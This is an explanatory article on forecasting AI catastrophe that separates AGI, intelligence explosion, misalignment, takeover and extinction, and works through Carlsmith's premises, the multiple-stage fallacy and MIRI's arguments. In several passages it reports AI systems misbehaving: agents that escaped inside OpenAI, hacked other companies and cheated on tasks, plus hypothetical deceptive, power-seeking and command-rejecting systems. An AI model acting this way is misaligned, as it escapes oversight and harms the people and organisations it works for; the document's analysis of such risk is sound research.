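# Forecasting transformative AI, misaligned goals and human extinction as separate problems

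## Four questions behind one number

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach certain levels of ability and what will then happen to people. Its best-known estimate is p(doom), an informal name for someone's probability that AI ends in disaster. People usually give it as one percentage, but it depends on at least four questions. When will AI match skilled people at most work? Will progress then accelerate out of control? Will the resulting systems have aims that their makers did not intend? Will everybody die? Evidence that settles one of these questions may have almost no bearing on the others.

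Such figures reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Less than an hour and a half later, according to timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Two days after the resignation, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026).

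Coxon reported a belief he attributed to other people, with a date but no probability. Hubinger gave his own probability for a period ending in September 2036.

### How ten years became four

Some of the coverage conflated the two posts. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date and attributes the result to Coxon, although the article quotes both men correctly. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's sentence word for word, but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (The News International, 2026) has "within the next decade" in the text but "within the decade" under the headline, which changes the meaning.

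The reverse error also occurred. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's ten-year window to Coxon. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the host attributed the 10% to Coxon without stating a period, a few minutes after his guest had given the figure correctly.

If the risk is the same in every year, the misquotation more than doubles Hubinger's estimate. With a risk of exactly 10% over ten years, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.9. The chance of getting through the first four is 0.9 raised to the power 4/10, or about 0.96, so the risk over those four years is about 4%. A steady risk that reached 10% in four years would reach about 23% in ten.

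Even "by 2030" is ambiguous. At the same steady rate, the risk is about 3.4% if the phrase means the start of that year and 4.4% if it means the end.

The even spread is only a reference point, and Hubinger probably doesn't assume it. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and that he was worried about AI soon developing and improving itself. This suggests a risk that is small now and rises once self-improving systems exist. Calculating the four-year figure from the ten-year one therefore requires knowing when he expects those systems. A good part of his 10% could fall before the end of 2030 if he expects them in 2028, but hardly any would if he expects them in 2034.

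### Extinction and other bad outcomes

The coverage blurred the event being forecast as well as its date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which is not the same as extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives a fuller statement. Christiano expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and "if that happens then most people could die". He describes the deaths as a possible result of losing control, not an expected one, and refers to most people rather than everyone.

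Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also wrote that he did not know his probabilities for "literal extinction", though he thought humanity would need luck to avoid the various bad outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. A table of p(doom) figures can therefore mix estimates of different events. For example, Shendruk defines the term as the probability of extinction and lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%, but Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

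### The events, and the step between the last two

The first question is about general capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does most non-physical work at least as well as skilled people, though the threshold varies between surveys. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress caused by AI improving AI. A model helps build a successor that is better at building AI, and each round takes less time or yields more. Researchers call this mechanism recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is the most discussed of the several meanings of "technological singularity".

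Misaligned goals are aims that an AI system pursues against the intentions of its developers. Extinction is the death of every human being.

AI takeover is an outcome between misaligned goals and extinction, in which misaligned systems hold effectively all power. A takeover need not kill anyone. Disempowerment is a broader category, the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, with or without deaths. It could happen slowly, as people hand over one decision after another. Existential catastrophe is broader still and covers extinction, disempowerment and any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. A forecast is therefore inconsistent if it gives extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe over the same period.

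The worst case that worries people like Coxon requires the whole sequence, which can stop at any point. Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* described it roughly this way on PBS News Hour: models begin to train themselves, perhaps within a couple of years; some learn to reject human commands; they gain control of drones or robots; and they may then decide that their objectives don't require people.

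AGI could arrive without an intelligence explosion. AI systems might do the work of good engineers while chip factories and power stations still take years to build. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) notes that models may help design better software, but adding computing capacity still involves physical infrastructure and decisions by organisations. The paper adds that these constraints do not guarantee slow progress, since better algorithms get more out of existing machines.

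An intelligence explosion could also produce systems that do exactly what their developers want. Those systems could still be dangerous, because someone might use them to make a biological weapon.

There is a real case of misaligned behaviour without a takeover. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. The agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. It is debatable whether they had goals in any deep sense, but OpenAI had not intended any of this, and people remained in charge of the world afterwards. The episode also came before any intelligence explosion, so the events need not happen in the order people usually list them.

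Finally, a takeover could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. AI systems that held all power might keep humans fed and housed but give them no say in anything that mattered.

Extinction could also happen outside the sequence. A person could in principle use AI to design a pathogen lethal enough to cause extinction, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone.

### What a complete forecast states

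Davila Montenegro asks for a clearly defined event and separate support for its date. To get from dangerous capabilities by 2030 to human extinction by the same year, a forecaster needs separate arguments that someone will deploy those capabilities, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will wipe out humanity by then. He also asks whether the judgement is the result of an experiment, the extrapolation of a trend or a personal probability.

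Together with the confusions of September, this shows that a forecast should state four things: the event, the period, the conditions assumed, and whose judgement it is. The conditions are the easiest to leave out. Christiano's forecast depends on the condition "if developers build superintelligence without better alignment", which doesn't fit in a headline.

The table lists five statements as Axios quoted or reported them in its two articles. The second, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), adds Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves).

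| Speaker | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given | None ("could") |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | None given | Above 10% |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "Next few years" | None given | None ("could") |
| Christiano | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | None given | Superintelligence without more robust alignment | None ("I expect") |
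| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | 25% |

Hubinger's forecast specifies an unambiguous event and a clear period, and he wrote "I personally think", which marks the number as his own judgement. Coxon and Marks, by contrast, were describing what AI developers in general believe. Axios opened its article by summing up all three as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which fits only Coxon exactly.

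### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Suppose AGI arrives within ten years in 50 out of 100 imagined futures, and people die out in 5 of those 50 and in none of the rest. The probability of extinction is then 5%, and the probability of extinction given AGI is 5 out of 50, or 10%. A reporter who quotes the 10% without the words "given AGI" makes extinction sound twice as likely as it is in this example.

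The rule for joining two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and the chain rule extends it to as many events as needed. Each new factor is the probability of the next event given *all* the earlier ones. Here is a chain with invented numbers, starting from a thousand versions of the next ten years:

| Event | Futures remaining | Probability given the steps before |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
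| An intelligence explosion follows | 250 of 500 | 50% |
| The resulting systems have misaligned goals | 100 of 250 | 40% |
| They take over | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Everyone dies | 20 of 50 | 40% |

Multiplying the right-hand column gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, the same 20 futures in a thousand. Someone who held exactly these beliefs could truthfully answer a question about p(doom) with 2% (extinction), 5% (takeover), 8% (extinction given an intelligence explosion) or 20% (takeover given an intelligence explosion). The 2% covers only the futures that pass through every step, so it excludes extinction by a human-made weapon and any takeover without an intelligence explosion before it.

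The same number can also come from different beliefs. Suppose two people each put the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, and both think it could happen only through superintelligence. One thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving in that time and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. The other is certain it will arrive and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence did arrive, the first person's estimate would rise to 50% and the second's would stay at 10%.

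Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead, because the uncertainties may be linked. Each probability after the first should be conditional on the earlier steps. If someone separately gives misaligned goals a 20% chance and takeover a 20% chance, multiplying them gives a 4% chance of both. But a takeover by definition involves misaligned systems, so the right answer is 20%. Real links are seldom that tight, but a race between companies, for instance, could make misaligned goals more likely and also weaken the safeguards meant to contain them. A forecaster who treated the two steps as independent would then underestimate the chance of both.

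People who work on these questions disagree about how useful such a chain is. Some want to forecast each link separately, from its own evidence, and join the forecasts with conditional probabilities. Others think that once superintelligence exists, every later link has a probability close to one, so the only open question is whether anyone will build it. *The Problem* predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if developers create smarter-than-human AI this decade. It gives the view of research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence.

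A third camp doubts that the numbers deserve any weight. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, partly agrees. Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". If these critics are right, splitting the number into five factors doesn't make it more reliable, because each factor is also a guess.

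## The case for separate forecasts joined by conditional probabilities

Forecasters who estimate each link separately can accept that every estimate is a judgement, but they argue that the judgements rest on different evidence and that a single percentage doesn't show which evidence went into it. Trends in computing power and test scores help forecast when AI will match skilled people, but they are a poor guide to the goals that training produces, which researchers study by experimenting on models. Whether people could stop a misaligned system depends on computer security, how many rival systems exist and how governments react to early accidents. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the case for worry along similar lines: capable enough systems will exist, some will have misaligned goals, some of those will seek power, and humanity will lose control as a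 result.

Anyone predicting extinction must also explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live scattered across the world in very different circumstances, and that some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI provide little evidence about whether AI systems could disempower everybody, let alone kill them.

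There is also some experimental support for breaking questions into parts. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants made a direct forecast, worked through the question in parts and could then revise their forecast. Sixty-nine percent kept their original answer, and those who changed it improved their Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) by 0.05 on average. This support is modest because the people who chose to revise may have had the most to correct, and because the researchers could check the answers, which nobody can yet do for a forecast of AI takeover.

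### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, specifically the disempowerment of humanity, by seeking power their makers never meant them to have.

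He calls the dangerous systems APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as research, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. An APS system could be mediocre at most jobs, so the threshold is different from AGI.

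Each credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 650 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
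| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 54 |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The 65% for feasibility came from Carlsmith's own view of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and by expert opinion. He invited readers with different forecasts to use their own number. He put incentives at 80%, because many of the tasks people want done seem to call for planning and strategic awareness. The other 20% was mostly for worlds in which collections of specialised systems do those jobs just as well.

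Carlsmith found alignment difficulty much harder to judge. Developers train a system until its measurable behaviour is good, but they neither directly control nor fully understand the objectives it ends up with. But training hard against visible power-seeking might work, and ordinary testing should catch many failures before release. The premise is also comparative, so it could be false even if alignment is difficult in absolute terms, as long as nobody would want to deploy the misaligned alternatives. People would want to deploy a misaligned system that pretended to be aligned, but he thought such deception a fairly specific behaviour and was unsure how common it would be.

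He expected that if misaligned systems were easier to build and tempting to use, the less careful developers would use them and the rest would feel pressure to follow, so he put the chance of high-impact failures at 65%. His main doubt was that smaller accidents would alert people first. The trillion-dollar threshold for such failures is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still far short of the disempowerment of humanity. But by that point people would already have failed to react to many warnings, and he put the chance that the failures would go on to disempower humanity at 40%. He admitted that he hadn't thought much about the last premise, which is in doubt because a future run by such systems might turn out to be good.

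Carlsmith treated the 5% as a rough estimate. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%. A chain of conditional probabilities is supposed to show which premises account for such a change, but his note gives no new credences for them.

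The chain is easy to update when new evidence affects only one step. Someone who now regards APS systems as certain by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product to about 8%. This assumes that the later credences stay the same, but they might change, since systems that arrive early leave less time to prepare.

### The same six questions, answered by other people

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to assess the report and, where they could, to give their own probabilities. In the twelve published reviews, estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave alignment difficulty a 0.1% chance and disempowerment 0.5%.

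Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters the questions. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The table shows their median answers from May 2023 alongside the answers of Carlsmith and four reviewers. The reviewers are Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI; the philosopher David Wallace; an anonymous engineer on an AI research team; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress.

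| Forecaster | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment harder | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
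| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The estimates remain far apart despite their shared structure, but that structure shows where the forecasters disagree. Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet they give the same probabilities for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. The whole difference comes from feasibility, disempowerment and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, so debating how hard alignment is would not help them resolve it.

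Wallace and the engineer arrive at the same 2% for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 but thought they would be quite dangerous if built. Multiplying his credences for the later steps gives a risk of 17% once such systems are feasible. The engineer was nearly certain that APS systems would be feasible but expected people to learn from early accidents, and the same calculation gives about 2.5%. The arrival of APS systems would multiply Wallace's forecast by ten but barely change the engineer's.

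The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about everything up to and including alignment difficulty, and far less worried about what would follow. The arrival of capable, hard-to-align systems therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement with him. They also gave only a 40% probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, a question Carlsmith regards as largely ethical. He lowered his own estimate slightly after seeing their answers.

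### Three numbers from one person

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Paul Christiano's 2023 breakdown shows how much the estimate depends on the wording of the question. He gave a 22% probability of an AI takeover and a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% probability that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years.

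A reader might take these for three attempts at the same forecast. They are probabilities of three overlapping events, and the parts he listed fit together like this:

| Outcome | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover in which most people die | 11 |
| AI takeover in which most people survive | 11 |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9 |
| Future irreversibly damaged in some other way | 15 |
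| None of these | 54 |

The top two rows add up to 22, the two rows with mass death to 20, and all the rows except the last to 46. The deaths without a takeover come from causes such as a more destructive war or the upheaval caused by powerful AI. The other kinds of damage include a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments that nobody can undo. Christiano gave no separate figure for human extinction.

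His takeover figure combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over with a 7% chance that smarter systems built by those AIs take over later. The 7% covers takeovers "some day further down the line", yet he included all of it in a total meant to cover ten years.

Christiano's 20% and Carlsmith's 5% are also not directly comparable. Christiano's ten years start when powerful AI arrives, whereas Carlsmith's period ends in 2070 and his estimate includes the chance that the systems do not arrive by then. Comparing the two would also require Christiano's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. Christiano also warned that he might say 50% one day and 66% or 33% the next, and that only the 15% had much to do with his day job.

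### A formal version

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) write the chain as a tree with four junctions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Transformative AI arrives within the chosen period with probability p1. They define it as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people, a higher bar than AGI or Carlsmith's APS systems. If it arrives, it takes over decision-making with probability p2. If it takes over, its goals are misaligned from the start with probability p3. If its goals are aligned at first, there is a probability p4 that the system is "non-corrigible", meaning it will not correct its goals when circumstances change or its makers' understanding improves.

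Doom, which here covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, lies at the end of two branches:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

The left-hand term is the probability of a takeover by a system that was misaligned from the start. The right-hand term is the probability of a takeover by a system that starts out friendly and later goes wrong, perhaps because its projects have unforeseen side effects. If every junction is set at 50%, the terms are 12.5% and 6.25%, which add up to about 19%. A single chain through initial misalignment would leave out the right-hand term, a third of the total.

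In this tree, "takeover" also includes people voluntarily handing decisions to AI, even if the AI is perfectly aligned. Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, which they call cornucopia, requires a takeover because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back growth. Their p2 is therefore not comparable with Christiano's 22%.

They tried out values that roughly reproduce well-known p(doom) figures, while stressing that the values are their own illustrations. Three of these show how little the total reveals. The last column multiplies out the branch on which AI takes over and stays aligned:

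| p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p(doom) | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |

Someone who accepted the forecasts in the bottom row would have a strong reason to build the technology, and someone who accepted those in the top row would lack that reason, even though their probabilities of doom differ by only four percentage points.

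The tree also has gaps. It assumes that every misaligned takeover leads to doom and that AI that doesn't take over poses no existential risk. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that this leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main objection to these chains is that they produce probabilities that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, named the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* and illustrated it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

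Yudkowsky granted that a low estimate in August might have been reasonable. The mistake was in the 50% estimates for the late stages. Those were supposed to be conditional on Trump having already won the early stages, and in that case he was plainly a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a forecaster can't decide between two pictures of the world and finds them equally likely. In world A alignment is hard and control is weak, so misalignment has an 80% chance, and takeover given misalignment also has an 80% chance. In world B both chances are 10%. Imagine a hundred futures of each kind:

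| | World A | World B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AI is misaligned | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Misaligned AI takes over | 64 | 1 | 65 |

The true chance of takeover is 65 in 200, or 32.5%. But a forecaster who takes each step on its own will average 80% and 10%, get 45% both times, and multiply 0.45 by 0.45 to reach about 20%. The 45% for misalignment is correct, but the 45% for takeover given misalignment is too low, because 80 of the 90 futures with misaligned AI belong to world A. A forecaster who learns that AI is misaligned should therefore conclude that world A is probably the real one. The chance of takeover given misalignment is 65 in 90, or 72%, and 0.45 × 0.72 gives the correct 32.5%.

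Multiplying the averages produces a larger error in longer chains. With another step that is 80% likely in world A and 10% likely in world B, the true probability of the whole chain is about 26%, but multiplying the averages gives 9%.

Multiplying the averages can also overstate the risk. If people were most alert to misalignment in the world where it was frequent, takeover given misalignment might be 10% likely in world A and 80% likely in world B. The true chance of takeover would then be 8%, but multiplying the averages would still give 20%. Carlsmith hopes that early accidents will prompt a response, which would create a link of this kind. So the objection depends on the links mostly running in one direction.

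Failures of different safeguards plausibly share causes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing together would be one in ten billion. If a shared cause made them always fail together, the chance would be 10%, and using all ten would be no safer than using one.

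Yudkowsky also objects that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone reluctant to go above 80% on any single premise can give at most about 26% to all six being true, however strong the evidence. A sceptic can lower the result further by listing more stages. The reference entry *multiple stage fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's advice to give up the method, which he calls "a doomed methodology".

That reluctance to be extreme has different effects depending on how the forecaster sets up the question. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity might survive. A scientific barrier might prevent powerful AI, the world might ban the research, powerful systems might have tolerable goals, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, where "destroys" includes near-extinction and a loss of autonomy.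 If each has a 50% chance of succeeding once the ones before it have failed, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each it is 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%.

Soares, by contrast, thinks survival requires many things to go right. If people had to succeed at four things with a 50% chance at each, their chance of survival would be 6.25% and the risk nearly 94%. The same noncommittal 50% estimates can therefore produce a low or high risk, depending on whether disaster or survival requires all four events. A list of separate routes to disaster can mislead in a similar way, an error that *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes as the reverse of the one Yudkowsky identified. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of disaster, but a person may have written 10% for most of them when they meant "very unlikely".

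The fallacy may have affected the answers to Carlsmith's questions. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. Kokotajlo's credences multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Neither gap proves that it did, because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the products, and a direct estimate can include routes that the premises leave out.

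The same structure can also produce a high estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares used a three-premise version that Carlsmith had added to check for bias toward low answers. Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares used 85%, 95% and 95% and got 77%, which he still thought was too low. He thought the gap reflected a disagreement with Carlsmith about AI itself, whatever the method's faults.

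### What careful conditioning fixes

The reply to Yudkowsky is that the arithmetic is correct. The chain rule holds for any events, however closely linked, as long as each probability actually assumes that the earlier steps happened. In the two-worlds example, using 72% instead of 45% removes the error.

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky called his estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an "egregious" example. Kaufman's probabilities were already conditional. For example, he had rated it unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a civilisation that got that far would have very cheap computers. Businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and in his experience this works much better than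 guessing the overall share directly. He also noted that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples of failure, one of them disputed.

The business comparison is weaker than it looks because a company can measure how many visitors pass each stage, and nobody can do that for AI takeover. Careful conditioning removes the error in principle, but it requires forecasters to imagine having seen several surprising things happen and to reason as if they had absorbed them, which Kaufman conceded is really hard.

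Carlsmith observes that estimating the probability of the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere complains that when multiplying the conditional probabilities gives a low number, people around him treat it only as a sign of bias. The number might also be low because the risk requires several things to go wrong, and he would give some probability to each explanation.

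Conditioning does nothing at all about paths that the chain omits. Carlsmith's product is the probability that all six of his premises are true, and a catastrophe could happen with one of them false. Someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. The full sum is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe through the chain) + P(catastrophe by any other path)

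and the right-hand term is never negative, which makes his 5% a lower bound if its factors are right. He would have added a percentage point or two for other routes to a power-seeking catastrophe. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, got 30% from the six premises but put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. That wider category includes people misusing systems that work exactly as intended, which Carlsmith deliberately left out.

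Sempere also distrusts long chains of premises built on vague concepts that may not fit the systems people eventually make. If "strategic awareness" comes in degrees, or is present in some tasks and absent in others, there may be no fact about whether Carlsmith's first premise came true. Sempere suggests asking separately whether the chain is sound and what the risk is if it isn't. A forecaster who gave Carlsmith's chain a 70% chance of being roughly right, and put the risk at 15% otherwise, would get 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%. More than half of that 8% comes from the 15% estimate, which isn't broken into steps that anyone can check.

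## The case that superintelligence would bring the other outcomes with it

Splitting a forecast into a chain of conditional probabilities adds little if almost all of them are close to one. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Soares, hold roughly this view. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*) and with anything like the present understanding of AI. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building it any time soon "would be a death sentence".

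Both statements are claims that if someone builds superintelligence, misaligned goals, takeover and extinction would each follow with high probability, not predictions that anyone will build it. Yudkowsky avoids putting a number on this. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of an existential catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment, but adds that Yudkowsky doesn't stand behind the figure.

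### A deadline more than a date

Yudkowsky and his colleagues have long treated the questions as logically distinct. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) lists the intelligence explosion as one of five factual claims, separate from the claims about what an AI would want. Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a very fast takeoff is not necessarily good or bad, because the result depends on the AI's goals.

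Most of the book's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's fictional scenario suggests that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people, because it could copy itself instantly and think faster and without rest.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the outcome an "easy call" and the details of how it would happen "hard calls", and they don't claim to know the date. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* uses the story to argue that engineers judge feasibility better than timing. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, says that superforecasters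 gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI did so in July 2025.

MIRI expects the timing of superintelligence to stay unclear until it is imminent or already exists, so governments can't wait for a reliable date before acting. The date matters because by then people need either far better alignment methods or a ban that works.

If extinction would follow superintelligence 95% of the time, a forecast of superintelligence is almost a forecast of extinction. Someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance within ten years must then give extinction a 19% chance, and someone who gives it 60% must give extinction 57%. For a person who thinks extinction would follow only 5% of the time, the same change in the forecast raises the chance of extinction from 1% to 3%. The 95% figure applies to superintelligence built with present methods,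 so a later arrival could lower it by leaving more time for research.

Posting as So8res (2022), Soares also made a stronger claim in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He put the chance of ruin through misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%, without assuming that anyone builds superintelligence. Someone can accept the book's thesis without accepting that number. Harms describes MIRI's position as conditional doom but also conditional hope, because a global ban could stop anyone from building superintelligence.

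### Orthogonality and the step to misaligned goals

The argument relies on two theses set out by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding effective means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

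The argument in *Orthogonality*, on the book's website, starts with a person who makes tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. As long as the work pays, a competent cube-maker won't stop just because cubes are boring. *Orthogonality* then asks readers to imagine another mind in which the same calculations guide action directly, without a family or wages as the motive. That mind could make cubes just as skilfully. It might also do very well on an ethics exam, but its answers wouldn't affect what it did.

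The orthogonality thesis supports the step from superintelligence to misaligned goals by removing the hope that a clever enough system would see that its goals were pointless or cruel and choose better ones. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon defend a version of that hope. They accept the thesis for intelligence in the sense of skill at finding means to a goal, but argue that only a system with a richer intelligence, one that could reflect on its own goals, would threaten humanity. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini doubt this in *Artificial Intelligence*, because many people in history have endangered large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

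But the orthogonality thesis only concerns what is possible. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the space of possible designs contains both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the thesis leaves open how hard any particular goal is to instil. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* complains that the name encourages readers to infer a much stronger claim, since many take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would make alignment extremely unlikely.

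The book argues that misaligned goals are likely, not just possible, because training selects for behaviour and leaves the motive behind it uncertain. It compares this with evolution, which favoured people who ate energy-rich food but gave them a taste for sugar. Once people controlled their environment, they invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might find, once it had more power, that drugging them was the best way to get it.

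On this argument, a near miss would be so bad because human values are complex and fragile, in that losing one component could remove nearly all the value. MIRI compares this with dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number, which doesn't reach somebody who is 90% similar to him. It also describes an alien species with almost all human values but much less capacity for boredom, which might spend most of its computing power replaying a single best experience with slightly different pixels.

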